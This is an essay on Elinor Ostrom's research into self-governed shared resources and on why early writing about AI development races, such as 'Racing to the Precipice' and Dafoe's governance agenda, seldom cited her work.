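# Why early writing on AI risk rarely used Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources

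## Hardin's tragedy and what Ostrom found

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how people share fisheries, forests, pastures and water. In 2009 she became the first woman to receive the Nobel prize in economics, which she shared with Oliver Williamson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chose her for her analysis of economic governance, especially of the commons. She had shown that the users of a shared resource often make and enforce their own rules for it, without a government taking it over or anyone dividing it into private plots.

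Early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence compared a race between AI developers to a tragedy of the commons or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what seems sensible for itself and all of them end up worse off. They seldom mentioned Ostrom, although her best-known book challenges those two models. None of them is known to have explained why, so any explanation has to be inferred from what they read, cited and believed.

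### The pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. The extra animal also wears down the grass, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and together they ruin the pasture, though none of them is stupid or malicious. Hardin described pollution as the same problem in reverse, with people putting something into the commons instead of taking something out. Each polluter finds it cheaper to discharge his waste than to clean it.

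Hardin saw two remedies. One was private property, which he thought worked for land and food. Air and rivers are hard to fence, so for them he wanted coercive laws or taxes, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". That phrase alone would cover much of what Ostrom later found in the field, but his examples were taxes, parking meters and the law against bank robbery, all imposed by the state.

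Scholars soon restated the pasture as a game. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) uses a version in which two herders, A and B, share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals, L, for a season. Each herder can graze half that number or as many as he can sell at a profit. The first figure in each cell below is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B grazes L/2 | B grazes all he can |
|---|---|---|
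| A grazes L/2 | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| A grazes all he can | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A earns 10 by holding back too and 11 by overgrazing. If B overgrazes, A loses 1 by holding back and breaks even by overgrazing. A therefore does better by overgrazing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both end up with nothing when they could have had 10 each. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners, questioned separately, who each do better to confess whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. Overgrazing by both is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, because a herder who held back alone would drop from 0 to −1. Restraint by both is not an equilibrium, because either herder could earn 1 more by overgrazing.

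The game fascinated academics, who had published more than 2,000 papers on it by 1975. The economist Mancur Olson reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested people will not usually work for a common goal unless the group is small or something compels them. Scholars used Hardin's phrase even more widely, and Ostrom found them applying it to famine in the Sahel, acid rain, urban crime, overspending by the US Congress, international cooperation and the organisation of the Mormon Church.

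### Open access is not a commons

Ostrom accepted the arithmetic and thought the models extremely useful for explaining how rational people can, under some circumstances, produce results that none of them wants. She objected when writers used the models as metaphors and then based policy on the metaphor. A modeller holds the rules of the game fixed to analyse it, and readers come to believe that the rules are fixed in the world as well. The two prisoners cannot change their situation, because they are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms, but herders who have known each other for years can talk, reach an agreement and appoint someone to watch the meadow.

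Hardin's pasture is open access, meaning that nobody has the right to exclude anyone else and nothing limits use. In a historical commons, a known group of villagers usually held the rights and had rules about how many animals each could graze. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop drew this distinction in 1975, before Ostrom's book, and she credited them with it. Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited* makes much the same criticism, that Hardin conflated the pasture with the arrangements for using it and so underestimated the commons as a form of governance.

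The term "common-pool resource" refers to the physical resource, whatever rules govern its use. It is a resource, such as a fishery or an aquifer, from which it is hard to exclude users and where each user's take leaves less for others. It shares the first property with public goods like national defence and the second with private goods like food. The same fishery can be under open access one decade and strict local rules the next, but it remains a common-pool resource because the physical difficulty of keeping users out hasn't changed.

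Policy writers who missed this tended to propose a single solution. The political scientist William Ophuls argued in 1973 that only a government with major coercive powers could avert the tragedy, and Robert J. Smith wrote in 1981 that only creating private property rights could. Ostrom pointed out that they could not both be right, and that both assumed change must come from outside the group using the resource.

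Her first counterexample was the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had fought over the best spots by the early 1970s. Their cooperative developed new rules through more than a decade of trial and error. Each September, the fishers list every usable site, spaced so that no net blocks the next one, and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, so everyone gets an equal chance at the migrating fish. Cheating is nearly pointless because whoever has the right to a good site that day will arrive early and defend it. The fishers have settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse.

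### How Ostrom worked

One fishery proves only that an exception exists, so Ostrom relied on other people's fieldwork as well as her own. In the mid-1980s she realised that anthropologists, historians, rural sociologists, foresters and others had already written detailed studies of shared resources, often in obscure publications, and that they mostly cited people in their own discipline. Her colleagues at Indiana University compiled a bibliography that soon ran to nearly 1,000 cases and later approached 5,000. Her group chose a much smaller set of these for close study, accepting a case only if its author had done extended fieldwork and reported on the structure of the resource, the users and their behaviour, the rules they followed, and the results. She then compared institutions that had lasted with others that had failed or looked fragile. She used "institution" to mean the rules people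 actually follow, written or not, and the means of making and enforcing them.

Ostrom deliberately kept the scope narrow. The resources in the book are renewable and scarce, each lies within one country, and each has between 50 and 15,000 users who depend on it heavily for their income. The users can seriously harm one another but can do little harm to outsiders, which rules out most pollution. Ostrom compared this to a biologist choosing a simple organism in which a process is easy to see. She also warned that the cases were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

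The long-lived cases included alpine meadows at Törbel in Switzerland, mountain commons in three Japanese villages, the irrigated farmlands, or *huertas*, of eastern Spain, and irrigation communities in the Philippines. Their rules had little in common, and even neighbouring Spanish systems divided water in different ways. Ostrom therefore looked for features underlying the specific rules. She found seven in all of the lasting cases and an eighth in the larger ones, and called them design principles.

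1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders can reap what the members save, and the members have little reason to save anything. Ostrom stressed that boundaries alone are not enough, because a closed group can still exhaust what it owns.
2. Rules that fit local conditions. Limits on when, how and how much people take match the resource, and match what each user must contribute in labour or money. Alicante, which has had a storage dam since 1594, auctions water on Sunday mornings. Murcia has less water and rations the time for which each farmer may keep his gate open.
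3. A say in the rules. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them, so the rules can follow local experience.
4. Monitoring. The people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. This keeps guards honest, and the users can dismiss a lazy one.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence, up to banishment. A light fine brings an occasional offender back into line without making an enemy of him.
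6. Cheap ways to settle disputes. Even a rule such as "each irrigator sends one person for a day to clean the canals" leaves room for argument. Does a child count? Is four hours a day's work? A quick local hearing stops such quarrels from eating away at the rule.
7. Recognition of the right to organise. Outside governments at least do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. Without that, anyone who dislikes a local rule can go over the heads of the people who made it.
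8. Nested layers. In large systems, small groups handle the problems of their own canal or district inside bigger bodies that look after the whole. The Spanish irrigators work at three or four levels.

Ostrom found that users monitored one another, which surprised theorists. They had expected people not to bother, since whoever catches and punishes a cheat bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom argued that good rules make monitoring easy. In a rotation system, the next farmer in line is already at the canal waiting for his turn, so he can watch the farmer before him. Monitoring also benefits the person doing it, who learns whether the others are keeping their word. Most users, she argued, promise to follow the rules, except in emergencies, as long as the others do, so they need to know how the others behave.

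People can break such promises for a time without abandoning them. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was stealing wood from the commons at night. Inspectors who saw it kept quiet, out of sympathy and because they expected the trouble to pass. The thieves tried to take no more than they needed, and the commons survived. In many formal models of repeated games, by contrast, a single breach sets off permanent retaliation by everyone.

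Ostrom called the list quite speculative and declined to claim that any of the eight principles was necessary for success. She had found them in arrangements that had survived for generations, and the origins of most of those arrangements are lost. To study how a group gets from unregulated use to working rules, she returned to the subject of her doctoral research.

### The groundwater under Los Angeles

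Greater Los Angeles sits on several basins of water-bearing sand and gravel. In 1985, pumping an acre-foot of water from them (the volume that covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,230 cubic metres) cost around $134, while imported water sold wholesale for $240. The basins are worth even more as storage. Replacing the short-term storage in West Basin alone with water towers and similar structures would have cost about $3 billion. But if users pump out more each year than naturally flows back in, the gravel can compact and lose its capacity, and seawater enters the basins near the coast.

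California law pushed them to do just that. Landowners had a right to the water under their land and shared any shortage in proportion. "Appropriators", mostly cities and water companies that served customers elsewhere, could take whatever surplus the landowners left, with priority for the earliest users. Under a third doctrine, prescription, anyone who openly took water that was *not* surplus for more than five years gained a right superior to the landowners' own. Nobody knew how much water a basin could yield or how much the others were pumping, so nobody could tell whether there was a surplus. A landowner who sued while there was still a surplus would lose, but one who waited too long might already have lost the right. Lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend it afterwards.

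The race ended first in Raymond Basin, a small inland basin that users had been overdrawing since 1913. The city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers put together. In the 1930s it tried and failed to negotiate a voluntary cut, and in 1937 it took the others to court. The court asked a state agency to investigate, which took until 1943 and cost about $53,000. The agency found that the producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, about a third more than the basin's safe yield of 21,900.

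Before the lawsuit, failed talks had meant more pumping, but now they meant that a judge would decide who bore the cut, and nobody could tell which doctrine he would favour. In Ostrom's simplified example, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and appropriators 18,000, and the total has to fall to about 22,000. If the judge sides with the appropriators, the landowners keep only 4,000. If he sides with the landowners, the appropriators keep only 10,000. A proportional cut leaves them with roughly 8,800 and 13,100, which is much better for each side than its worst case and saves both the cost of a long trial.

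Within six months the parties had drafted an agreement, and all but two of the 32 signed it. Its legal basis was that each producer, by openly taking water that belonged to the others for years, had gained prescriptive rights against all the rest. All the rights therefore ranked equally, and everyone would cut back by the same proportion. The judge adopted the agreement in December 1944. One holdout company challenged it, but the California Supreme Court upheld it. The producers also gained, for the first time, a firm right to a fixed share of the water, which they could lease or sell.

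Agreement was harder to reach in West Basin, on the coast, which had about 500 producers and none as dominant as Pasadena. Producers near the shore were losing their wells to salt water. Those inland thought they were safe, but a 1944 survey found no natural barrier against the sea anywhere in the basin. The producers formed an association to share information and talk, and three of them went to court in 1945. The state's report put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet, but by 1952 users were pumping 90,000. Even the supporters of restraint would not accept a two-thirds cut, so a committee of lawyers and engineers worked out that producers could give up 25 to 30 per cent without serious economic harm.

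They wrote the deal as a conditional promise. A producer who signed did not have to cut back until the holders of 80 per cent of the rights had also signed and the court had approved. Signatures passed that mark in 1954, and the water level began to rise. The inland city of Hawthorne refused to join and pumped more every year, at its neighbours' expense. After the final judgment of 1961, it appealed, lost, and cut back like the rest. The litigation lasted 18 years and cost about $3 million. Central Basin, next door, had watched all this. It hired private engineers before going to court in 1962, had an interim agreement within ten months, and spent about $450,000.

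The cuts still did not bring pumping down to the safe yield, so the two associations helped draft a state law allowing a new kind of public district that could tax pumping and buy water to refill the ground. Local voters approved one for West and Central Basins in 1959 by about four to one. Half a dozen public agencies came to share the work, including one that sold imported water and another that injected fresh water along the coast to keep out seawater. Ostrom called such a system polycentric, meaning that it has many partly independent centres of decision at different scales. She returned to the idea nearly two decades after the book, putting polycentric governance in the subtitle of her Stockholm prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009).

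Violations by the original parties were insignificant over a combined 107 years of agreements in the three basins. A court-appointed "watermaster" measures what each producer pumps and reports the figures to all of them every year. It does not prosecute, since any holder of a water right can go to court. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of its annual report to the company, which soon complied. Water in the managed basins cost on average between $185 and $236 per acre-foot, compared with an estimated $740 or so if the producers had lost the groundwater and replaced it with imports.

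Blomquist and Ostrom (1985) reported in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* that the water producers designed the solution in West Basin, and that no state or national government forced it on them. But public institutions had a part in every stage, and the producers' ability to use, create and alter those institutions was critical. Courts supplied an agreed estimate of the water, a threat that made compromise attractive, and a judgment that bound the holdouts. Pasadena had tried to do without the courts and failed.

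### Where it failed

Ostrom devoted a chapter of the book to failures and fragile cases, including two Turkish fisheries, other groundwater basins in California, and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka. An earlier passage describes a failure that outside reformers caused in village forests. In parts of Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, villages had owned their forests for generations and limited what people could cut. Governments then nationalised the forests, partly on advice that villagers could not manage them. They issued elaborate regulations but could not employ enough foresters to enforce them, and paid the ones they had so little that many took bribes. The villagers had lost the right to keep others out and no longer had much reason to limit their own cutting. The forests became open access, so a policy meant to prevent Hardin's tragedy created the conditions for it. The governments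 had withdrawn recognition of the users' right to organise, which is the seventh design principle, and the other principles could not be maintained without it.

Groups can also fail without outside interference. Ostrom listed several reasons. The users may be unable to communicate, may not trust each other, or may see no common future. Powerful members who profit from the present situation may block change, or conditions may shift faster than people can adapt. She wrote that some of these groups need outside help.

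Readers have often taken Ostrom for an opponent of government, private property, or both. *Governing the Commons* gives little support for that. She wrote that advocates of state control and advocates of privatisation both made claims that were too sweeping, and that most successful institutions mix public and private elements. The Los Angeles water producers, for example, ended up with tradable water rights and a tax-raising public district. *Addressing misperceptions of Governing the Commons* (2018) traces the misreading to her sharp criticism of Hardin. He had allowed only state control or privatisation. She added a third remedy, self-government by the users, which many readers took as a rejection of the other two.

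Ostrom wanted to know why some groups had escaped the trap while others went on destroying the resource they depended on. She did not claim that people who share a resource usually manage it well. She wrote that the long-lived cases demonstrate "the feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of lasting self-government in complex settings.

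## What the early AI risk texts actually cited

The usual complaint about early writing on AI risk is that it relied on Hardin and ignored Ostrom, who had answered him. Reference lists provide an imperfect check on both claims, because authors read more than they cite and many people say "tragedy of the commons" without having Hardin's article in mind. But the lists are the best available record of which works the authors chose to credit.

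The sample consists of seven texts from 2013 to 2019. The oldest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. It presents a race model, a formal model in which AI developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. A journal version followed in 2016. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) sets out a research agenda for a field that was then very new. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2018) is about what good policy would have to achieve if machines became far more intelligent than people. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) discusses whether some future invention will destroy civilisation unless the world first acquires much stronger policing and global governance.

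The other two texts come from outside the institute. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at the AI company OpenAI, is about how rival developers might keep one another from skimping on safety. *Superintelligence 28* is a March 2015 post for a reading group on the discussion site LessWrong.

| Text | Year | Hardin | Ostrom | Other sources on conflict and cooperation |
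|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, report | 2013 | No | No | None |
| *Superintelligence 28* | 2015 | No, but likens the race to a "tragedy of the commons" | No | Schelling; the race model |
| Journal version of the 2013 report | 2016 | Yes | No | Herman Kahn |
| Dafoe | 2018 | No | No | The race model; works on arms control and international norms |
| Bostrom and colleagues | 2018 | No | No | The race model; Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*; a handbook of transnational governance |
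| Bostrom | 2019 | No | No | The race model; Schelling |
| Askell and colleagues | 2019 | No | Unconfirmed | The race model; Schelling, Axelrod, Elster, Heckathorn |

Six of the seven texts do not mention Ostrom. Whether the seventh, a paper by Askell and colleagues, mentions her is unconfirmed, so it is not counted either way. Hardin appears once.

### One race model, two reference lists

The 2013 report is eight pages long and has seven references. Armstrong and colleagues cited I. J. Good and David Chalmers on how powerful advanced AI could be, Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky on how dangerous it could be, and two other papers on controlling it or giving it values compatible with ours. The remaining reference is Bostrom's article on information hazards, which are harms that come from true information. They cited it because the teams in their model generally take greater risks when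 they know how far along every team is.

None of the paper's seven references is about games, races or cooperation. Its model depends on finding a Nash equilibrium, yet it cites neither John Nash nor any other game theorist. The paper leaves out nearly all of social science, so it would be a mistake to read much into Ostrom's absence.

Ostrom's research would have been useful in one passage of "Racing to the Precipice". After working through its model of a race, the paper suggests building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. It adds that, with that much coordination, the teams could consider agreements that would move them away from the Nash equilibrium and so avoid a race to the bottom.

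The paper does not say who would draft such an agreement, how each team would know that the others were keeping it, or what would happen to a team that broke it. A footnote adds that secrecy can lower the danger in the model but can also damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. Ostrom had described how water producers in Los Angeles dealt with all of these problems, including their annual report on how much each had pumped. AI developers may not be able to do anything similar, but she had evidence on a point where the paper offers only a hope.

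The version published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016 lists twenty works instead of seven. The additions include Hardin's article and a work by Herman Kahn, the American strategist known for his writing on nuclear war. None of them is by Ostrom.

This is the only paper in the sample that fits the complaint exactly. By 2016 Hardin's article was 48 years old, Ostrom's book was 26, and seven years had passed since her Nobel prize. Presumably an author, referee or editor felt that the paper needed more support from older work, but on the commons it cites only Hardin. Nobody has explained in print how that happened.

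The paper also had more influence than its six pages might suggest. Dafoe, Bostrom (both alone and with colleagues), and Askell and colleagues all cited the journal version, and Dafoe also cited the 2013 report. None of them cited Hardin directly. A reader who followed their citations to the 2016 paper to learn where the idea of an AI race came from would have found Hardin in its references, but no sign that anyone had replied to him.

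### A suggestion from 2015

Between the two versions, someone proposed doing what the critics say the field never did. In March 2015, the LessWrong group reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) section by section reached the pages on collaboration. Bostrom worried that several projects competing for a large prize might all sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. *Superintelligence 28*, the group's post on those pages, summarises his argument and adds four notes.

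One note recommends *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, to anyone interested in the game theory. The next says that research on cooperation should help all the competitors, since none of them wants to destroy the world it is trying to take over. It compares their situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each competitor gains from neglecting safety and does everyone a little harm, although the winner of an AI race takes everything, unlike the users of a shared pasture. The note adds that academics seem quite interested in resolving such tragedies, "so perhaps that literature is worth trying to apply here."

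That is more or less the case for reading Ostrom, though the note, written six years after her prize, mentions neither her nor Hardin. It shows that at least one person close to these debates had seen the parallel and knew that scholars had worked on solutions. Very little searching would have led that person to *Governing the Commons*.

Nobody in the discussion did so. The post then lists eight possible research projects. One would examine international ventures such as Concorde, the Large Hadron Collider and the International Space Station. Another would survey the kinds of problem that civilisations have handled well or badly. A third would study which policies promote collaboration. Either of these last two could have included work on shared resources, but the list does not mention any.

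The comments didn't draw on Ostrom's work either. People discussed dictators, software teams and whether a developer could hide its progress from rivals. One commenter worried that Bostrom had spent too much time reasoning from first principles and too little talking to experts. Ostrom might have made a similar complaint, but the commenter wanted him to consult the literature on software development, international research projects and safety-critical code. Another asked for newer books like Schelling's and was surprised that the best one on offer was so old.

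The post also quotes Miles Brundage, who doubted that the simple race model matched reality. He said that many researchers might care about safety, that customers might reward companies that took it seriously, and that in some kinds of AI, safety and capability might support each other. He thought the model was most valuable for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. Four years later Brundage co-wrote the OpenAI paper with two others. It took up several of these points and cited far more research on cooperation than the race model paper had.

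A single note on a discussion site is weak evidence, especially since it was an aside and its writer hedged it with "perhaps". Still, it counts against any explanation that assumes the whole community failed to notice that an AI race resembles a commons problem.

### Where the later papers looked for help

Dafoe's agenda is the most important of the later texts for this question, because it was meant to tell newcomers what to read. It has more than fifty pages and well over a hundred footnotes, which cite books on penicillin, the Wright brothers and accidents with nuclear weapons, and articles on the spread of automation and its effects on politics. But the section on how to design institutions, where a reader might most expect to find Ostrom, has no footnotes.

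In that section Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote that building institutions to govern a community is a core part of political science and political economy. He mentioned public choice, social choice, comparative politics and the study of constitutions. He argued that people working on AI should learn from scholars in these fields and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but he named none of these scholars. He also called the wider topic, ideal governance, the least developed part of both the agenda and the field's work so far.

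Dafoe's section cites nobody, so Ostrom's absence from it is hard to read as a slight. He was pointing readers towards her discipline and seems to have thought the reading still had to be done.

He did cite sources on how to avoid or end a race. He listed norms, agreements, treaties and institutions as remedies for what he called "global public bads". His sources for these were Joseph Nye on norms against cyberwarfare, Richard Williamson on hard and soft law in arms control, and Emanuel Adler on how communities of experts helped bring about nuclear arms control. His historical precedents included the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

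Dafoe also offered six conjectures about when countries would cooperate on advanced AI, and gave no source for any of them:

- They see a strong common interest in an agreement.
- They already trust each other.
- They broadly agree on what compliance would mean.
- Anyone can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
- A country that is cheated does not lose much.
- There is otherwise little to gain by cheating.

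He thought AI looked unpromising on the last four. Ostrom's cases are relevant to most of the list, especially checking compliance. The irrigators' rotas would have suggested to him that ease of checking depends partly on design, though he could not have learned from them how to inspect a foreign laboratory.

A footnote by Dafoe comes even closer. It suggested studying how private companies had come to govern themselves across borders, and why some attempts had succeeded and others failed. Ostrom spent her career on the same question about villages. For further reading, Dafoe pointed to Sophie-Charlotte Fischer's list on industry self-regulation.

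Bostrom and colleagues drew on a narrower range of sources. They warned of "catastrophic global coordination failures", which could arise if someone found a cheap way to destroy humanity, if developers raced recklessly, or if countries competed to drop protections for digital workers. For the competitive dangers, they cited the 2016 race paper, an earlier chapter by Bostrom on human evolution, and *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote about fifteen of their roughly 75 references.

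Yet their idea of governance extended beyond states to the norms and arrangements that arise among technology firms, investors and non-governmental organisations, for which they cited a handbook of transnational governance. This is close to what Ostrom meant by an institution. They recommended strengthening existing global bodies and norms of cooperation, and practising on today's coordination problems before larger ones arrive. They also mentioned giving some actor enough of an advantage to stabilise the world if coordination failed. In a footnote they called for more research on global governance and on the possibility of world government, but they did not mention existing research on how people had managed without one.

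*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* does use the language of the commons. Bostrom wrote that the present world order lacks any reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems and "protecting global commons", especially where national security is at stake. In a note, he described someone who gains profit or prestige from a risky activity while the whole world bears the risk. Hardin's herdsman makes the same calculation when he overgrazes a shared pasture. Bostrom concluded that such cases may require stronger global governance, and he cited no one for either the problem or the remedy.

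He did look at how the world had handled shared problems. Efforts against global warming gave him little confidence that the world could deal with harder problems, but he acknowledged that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had succeeded. Comparing cases was also Ostrom's method, but he gave it only a few lines.

His references include research on the evolution of social spiders and a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak, so lack of curiosity cannot explain the gap. He cites Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, but not Hardin, Ostrom, or Mancur Olson, the economist of collective action. The only Olson on the list is K. B. Olson, who wrote about the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo.

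Askell and colleagues engaged with research on cooperation more than anyone else in the sample. They adapted their definition of a collective action problem from the philosopher Jon Elster, who had derived his from Schelling. In Elster's version, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues changed the condition so that each person does better by not cooperating, given what they expect the others to do.

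The change is small, but it means that reassurance could work. In the herders' game, a herder gains by overgrazing even when he is certain that his neighbour will hold back, so reassuring him is useless. Under the revised definition, a company that cuts corners because it expects its rivals to do the same might stop if it expected them to act responsibly. Cooperation, as they used the word, means developing AI responsibly "with the understanding that others will do likewise". The West Basin producers had put the same condition in their contract.

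Much of the rest of the paper covers similar ground. It cites Douglas Heckathorn's article on the "second-order free-rider problem", the puzzle of why anyone would take the trouble to make others cooperate. Ostrom had found an answer among irrigators who watched one another. The paper also discusses two cases of industry self-regulation: the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps operators share good practice. It notes that such schemes vary widely in how well they work, and recommends that companies open their work to scrutiny gradually, so that nobody has to take a large risk at any one step. Its questions for future research include what lessons history and other industries might hold.

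None of this required Ostrom's research, and the paper drew its definition and examples from other scholars. In 2019, a writer could produce a careful paper on cooperation between rivals, with a long list of references, from an entirely different branch of the literature. A missing citation to Ostrom is therefore weak evidence that a writer had given up on cooperation.

### How far the charge holds

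The first half of the charge, that these writers relied on Hardin, has little support. Only one of the seven texts cites him, and it is the second version of a paper whose first version did not. It is more plausible that his way of thinking is everywhere in these papers, since several describe people who gain individually from something that harms everyone. But the same idea appears in the prisoner's dilemma and in any textbook discussion of pollution, so by the time anyone wrote about AI races, an author could have picked it up without reading Hardin.

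The second half holds in all six texts where the answer is known. This is less damning than it sounds, because these writers mostly did not enter the argument about the commons, on Hardin's side or any other. For help with conflict and cooperation, they usually turned to game theory, arms control or one another. Schelling, whose work spans game theory and nuclear strategy, appears in three of the seven texts, and Hardin appears in one.

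If Hardin had persuaded the whole field that users of a shared resource cannot govern themselves, his name should appear in more than one place. A good explanation has to explain why the early texts cite Schelling but largely omit both Hardin and Ostrom.

Seven hand-picked texts cannot support an estimate of how often writers on AI risk cited anyone. They are also much less independent than they look. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote four of the six papers, and Dafoe two. Carl Shulman co-wrote the race model and is thanked for his help in three later papers. If this small circle of colleagues had not read Ostrom, that alone could account for most of the entries in the Ostrom column, and one colleague who knew her work could have changed several of them.

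The sample also leaves out the works through which many readers first met these ideas. It omits *Superintelligence*, although the reading-group post summarises a part of it, and *Meditations on Moloch* itself. It also omits Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about why institutions get stuck in bad arrangements, and *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). A serious discussion of Ostrom in any of these would be stronger evidence than her absence from a technical report. The four papers from 2018 and 2019 are weaker evidence about the field than the earlier ones, because by then other writers on AI had begun to discuss her work at length.

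The table also doesn't show whether six blanks out of seven is unusual. Most papers on most subjects do not cite Ostrom. The omission would be peculiar to AI risk only if writers on similar problems, such as arms races, pandemics or climate change, were already citing her.

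## Ostrom was little read in other fields too

Early writers on AI risk may not have known Ostrom's work. If most economists and philosophers had not read *Governing the Commons* either, its absence from a paper on AI races needs no special explanation. But this explains the absence only if Ostrom was little read in economics and philosophy, the AI writers took their ideas from those fields, and they did not come across her work some other way.

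### "Who is she?"

On 12 October 2009, the day Ostrom won the prize, Steven Levitt, a University of Chicago economist and co-author of the bestseller *Freakonomics*, wrote on his blog that he had never heard of her. He doubted that even one academic economist in five could have said the day before who she was or what she worked on. After reading her Wikipedia entry, he still could not recall an economist ever mentioning her name. Cafe Hayek's *Ostrom Does What Economists Should Do* (2009) quotes this part of his post and calls it unsurprising but distressing. Levitt conceded that his ignorance "reflects badly on me", and the blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2012) used those words as a headline on the day Ostrom died.

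Other observers described the same surprise. Education Next's *Nobel Prize Winner Elinor Ostrom and Her Theory of Co-Production* reported that economists were asking "Who is she?" rather than what she had done. Nobody in Harvard's informal betting pool had picked her, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Elinor Ostrom and a Nobel Reality Check for the Economics Field*. The political scientist Henry Farrell had seen a betting agency offer odds of 50 to 1 on her a few days earlier. He wrote in *The Ostrom Nobel* (2009) that he was surprised she was in the running at all, because he expected economists to keep the prize for their own.

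Levitt's one in five was a guess. In the same post, he also suspected that most assistant professors of economics had barely heard of Oliver Williamson, who shared the prize with Ostrom. Yet an article published that month by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described Williamson as one of the world's most cited living economists. If both were right, young economists could be unaware of someone their own discipline cited constantly. So although Levitt was well placed to know what his colleagues talked about, his guess may be a poor measure of how widely people read Ostrom.

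Still, even her admirers wrote as if they had to introduce her. One article celebrating the prize misspells her first name in its title, *The Uncommon Insight of Eleanor Ostrom*, and its abstract suggests that economists interested in public policy have much to gain from becoming familiar with her work.

Few political theorists have read Ostrom's book or used its ideas, according to *Elinor Ostrom, Governing the Commons*, a chapter in an Oxford Handbook. The chapter argues that they were wrong to think it irrelevant to questions of justice and morality. It also argues that theorists tend to assume, without proving it, that the nation-state is the main unit of analysis, and that they may be able to recognise a good solution but not design one. Their unfamiliarity with Ostrom is the best evidence for the unfamiliarity explanation, because Bostrom and Amanda Askell, the first author of the OpenAI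 paper on cooperation, are both philosophers, and political theory is the neighbouring field philosophers are most likely to know when they turn to questions of governance.

Ostrom was better known in political science. Levitt called her one of the most decorated political scientists around, and Farrell expected his colleagues to be "very, very happy". Dafoe, who comes from the same field, may never have read her book, but he had very likely heard of her.

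### Why economists remembered Hardin

Hardin was far better known than Ostrom, yet only one of the seven AI texts cites him. This suggests that familiarity did not decide who got cited.

Economists' treatment of Hardin suggests a reason. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, found that few economists engaged with his article in its first decade. Economists already had a theory of why people overuse shared resources, including a 1954 analysis of fisheries that Hardin had not mentioned. They mainly adopted his name for the problem. In 1975, one economist used "Hardin's apt phrase" for a familiar explanation based on missing property rights. Two others, in a 1982 work on fisheries, mentioned the article only in passing, as if obliged to cite it.

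Hardin's actual subject, overpopulation, disappeared as his idea spread. David Henderson, who edited an economics encyclopedia, commissioned an entry on the tragedy of the commons from Hardin and told him to leave out population, and Hardin agreed. Henderson recalled this in a discussion on the economics site Econlib (2015) and added that he preferred the encyclopedia entry to the original.

People had come to use the phrase "tragedy of the commons" without reading Hardin's article, and a writer who does that is unlikely to come across his critics. Ostrom had no phrase that could spread in the same way. She presented her results as eight principles and many case studies, so people who had not read her had little to repeat.

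The prize did not quickly change this. In the same 2015 post, Henderson wrote that most economists were familiar with Hardin's article, but he still had to explain what Ostrom had found. In 2019, Frischmann and colleagues complained that Hardin's distorted view of the commons often persisted in economic discussions.

Janssen, Smith-Heisters and colleagues (2019), in *‘Tragedy of the commons’ as conventional wisdom in sustainability education*, reported that Hardin's article had been among the most-assigned texts at American universities over the previous decade and was the 31st most cited article in the literature on climate change. They gave no matching figures for Ostrom. In March 2018 they surveyed instructors of introductory sustainability courses in the United States and the mailing list of an environmental studies association. Of the 275 who replied, 250 taught the tragedy of the commons.

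Among those 250, 42 per cent agreed that it demonstrates the need for outside intervention, and 35 per cent agreed that it is the foremost thinking on the commons and the one concept that students should learn. Only 10 per cent agreed that they were unfamiliar with alternative theories. Instructors with graduate training in the natural sciences were significantly more likely to agree with each statement than those trained in the social sciences. Those trained in economics or political science did not differ significantly from other social scientists.

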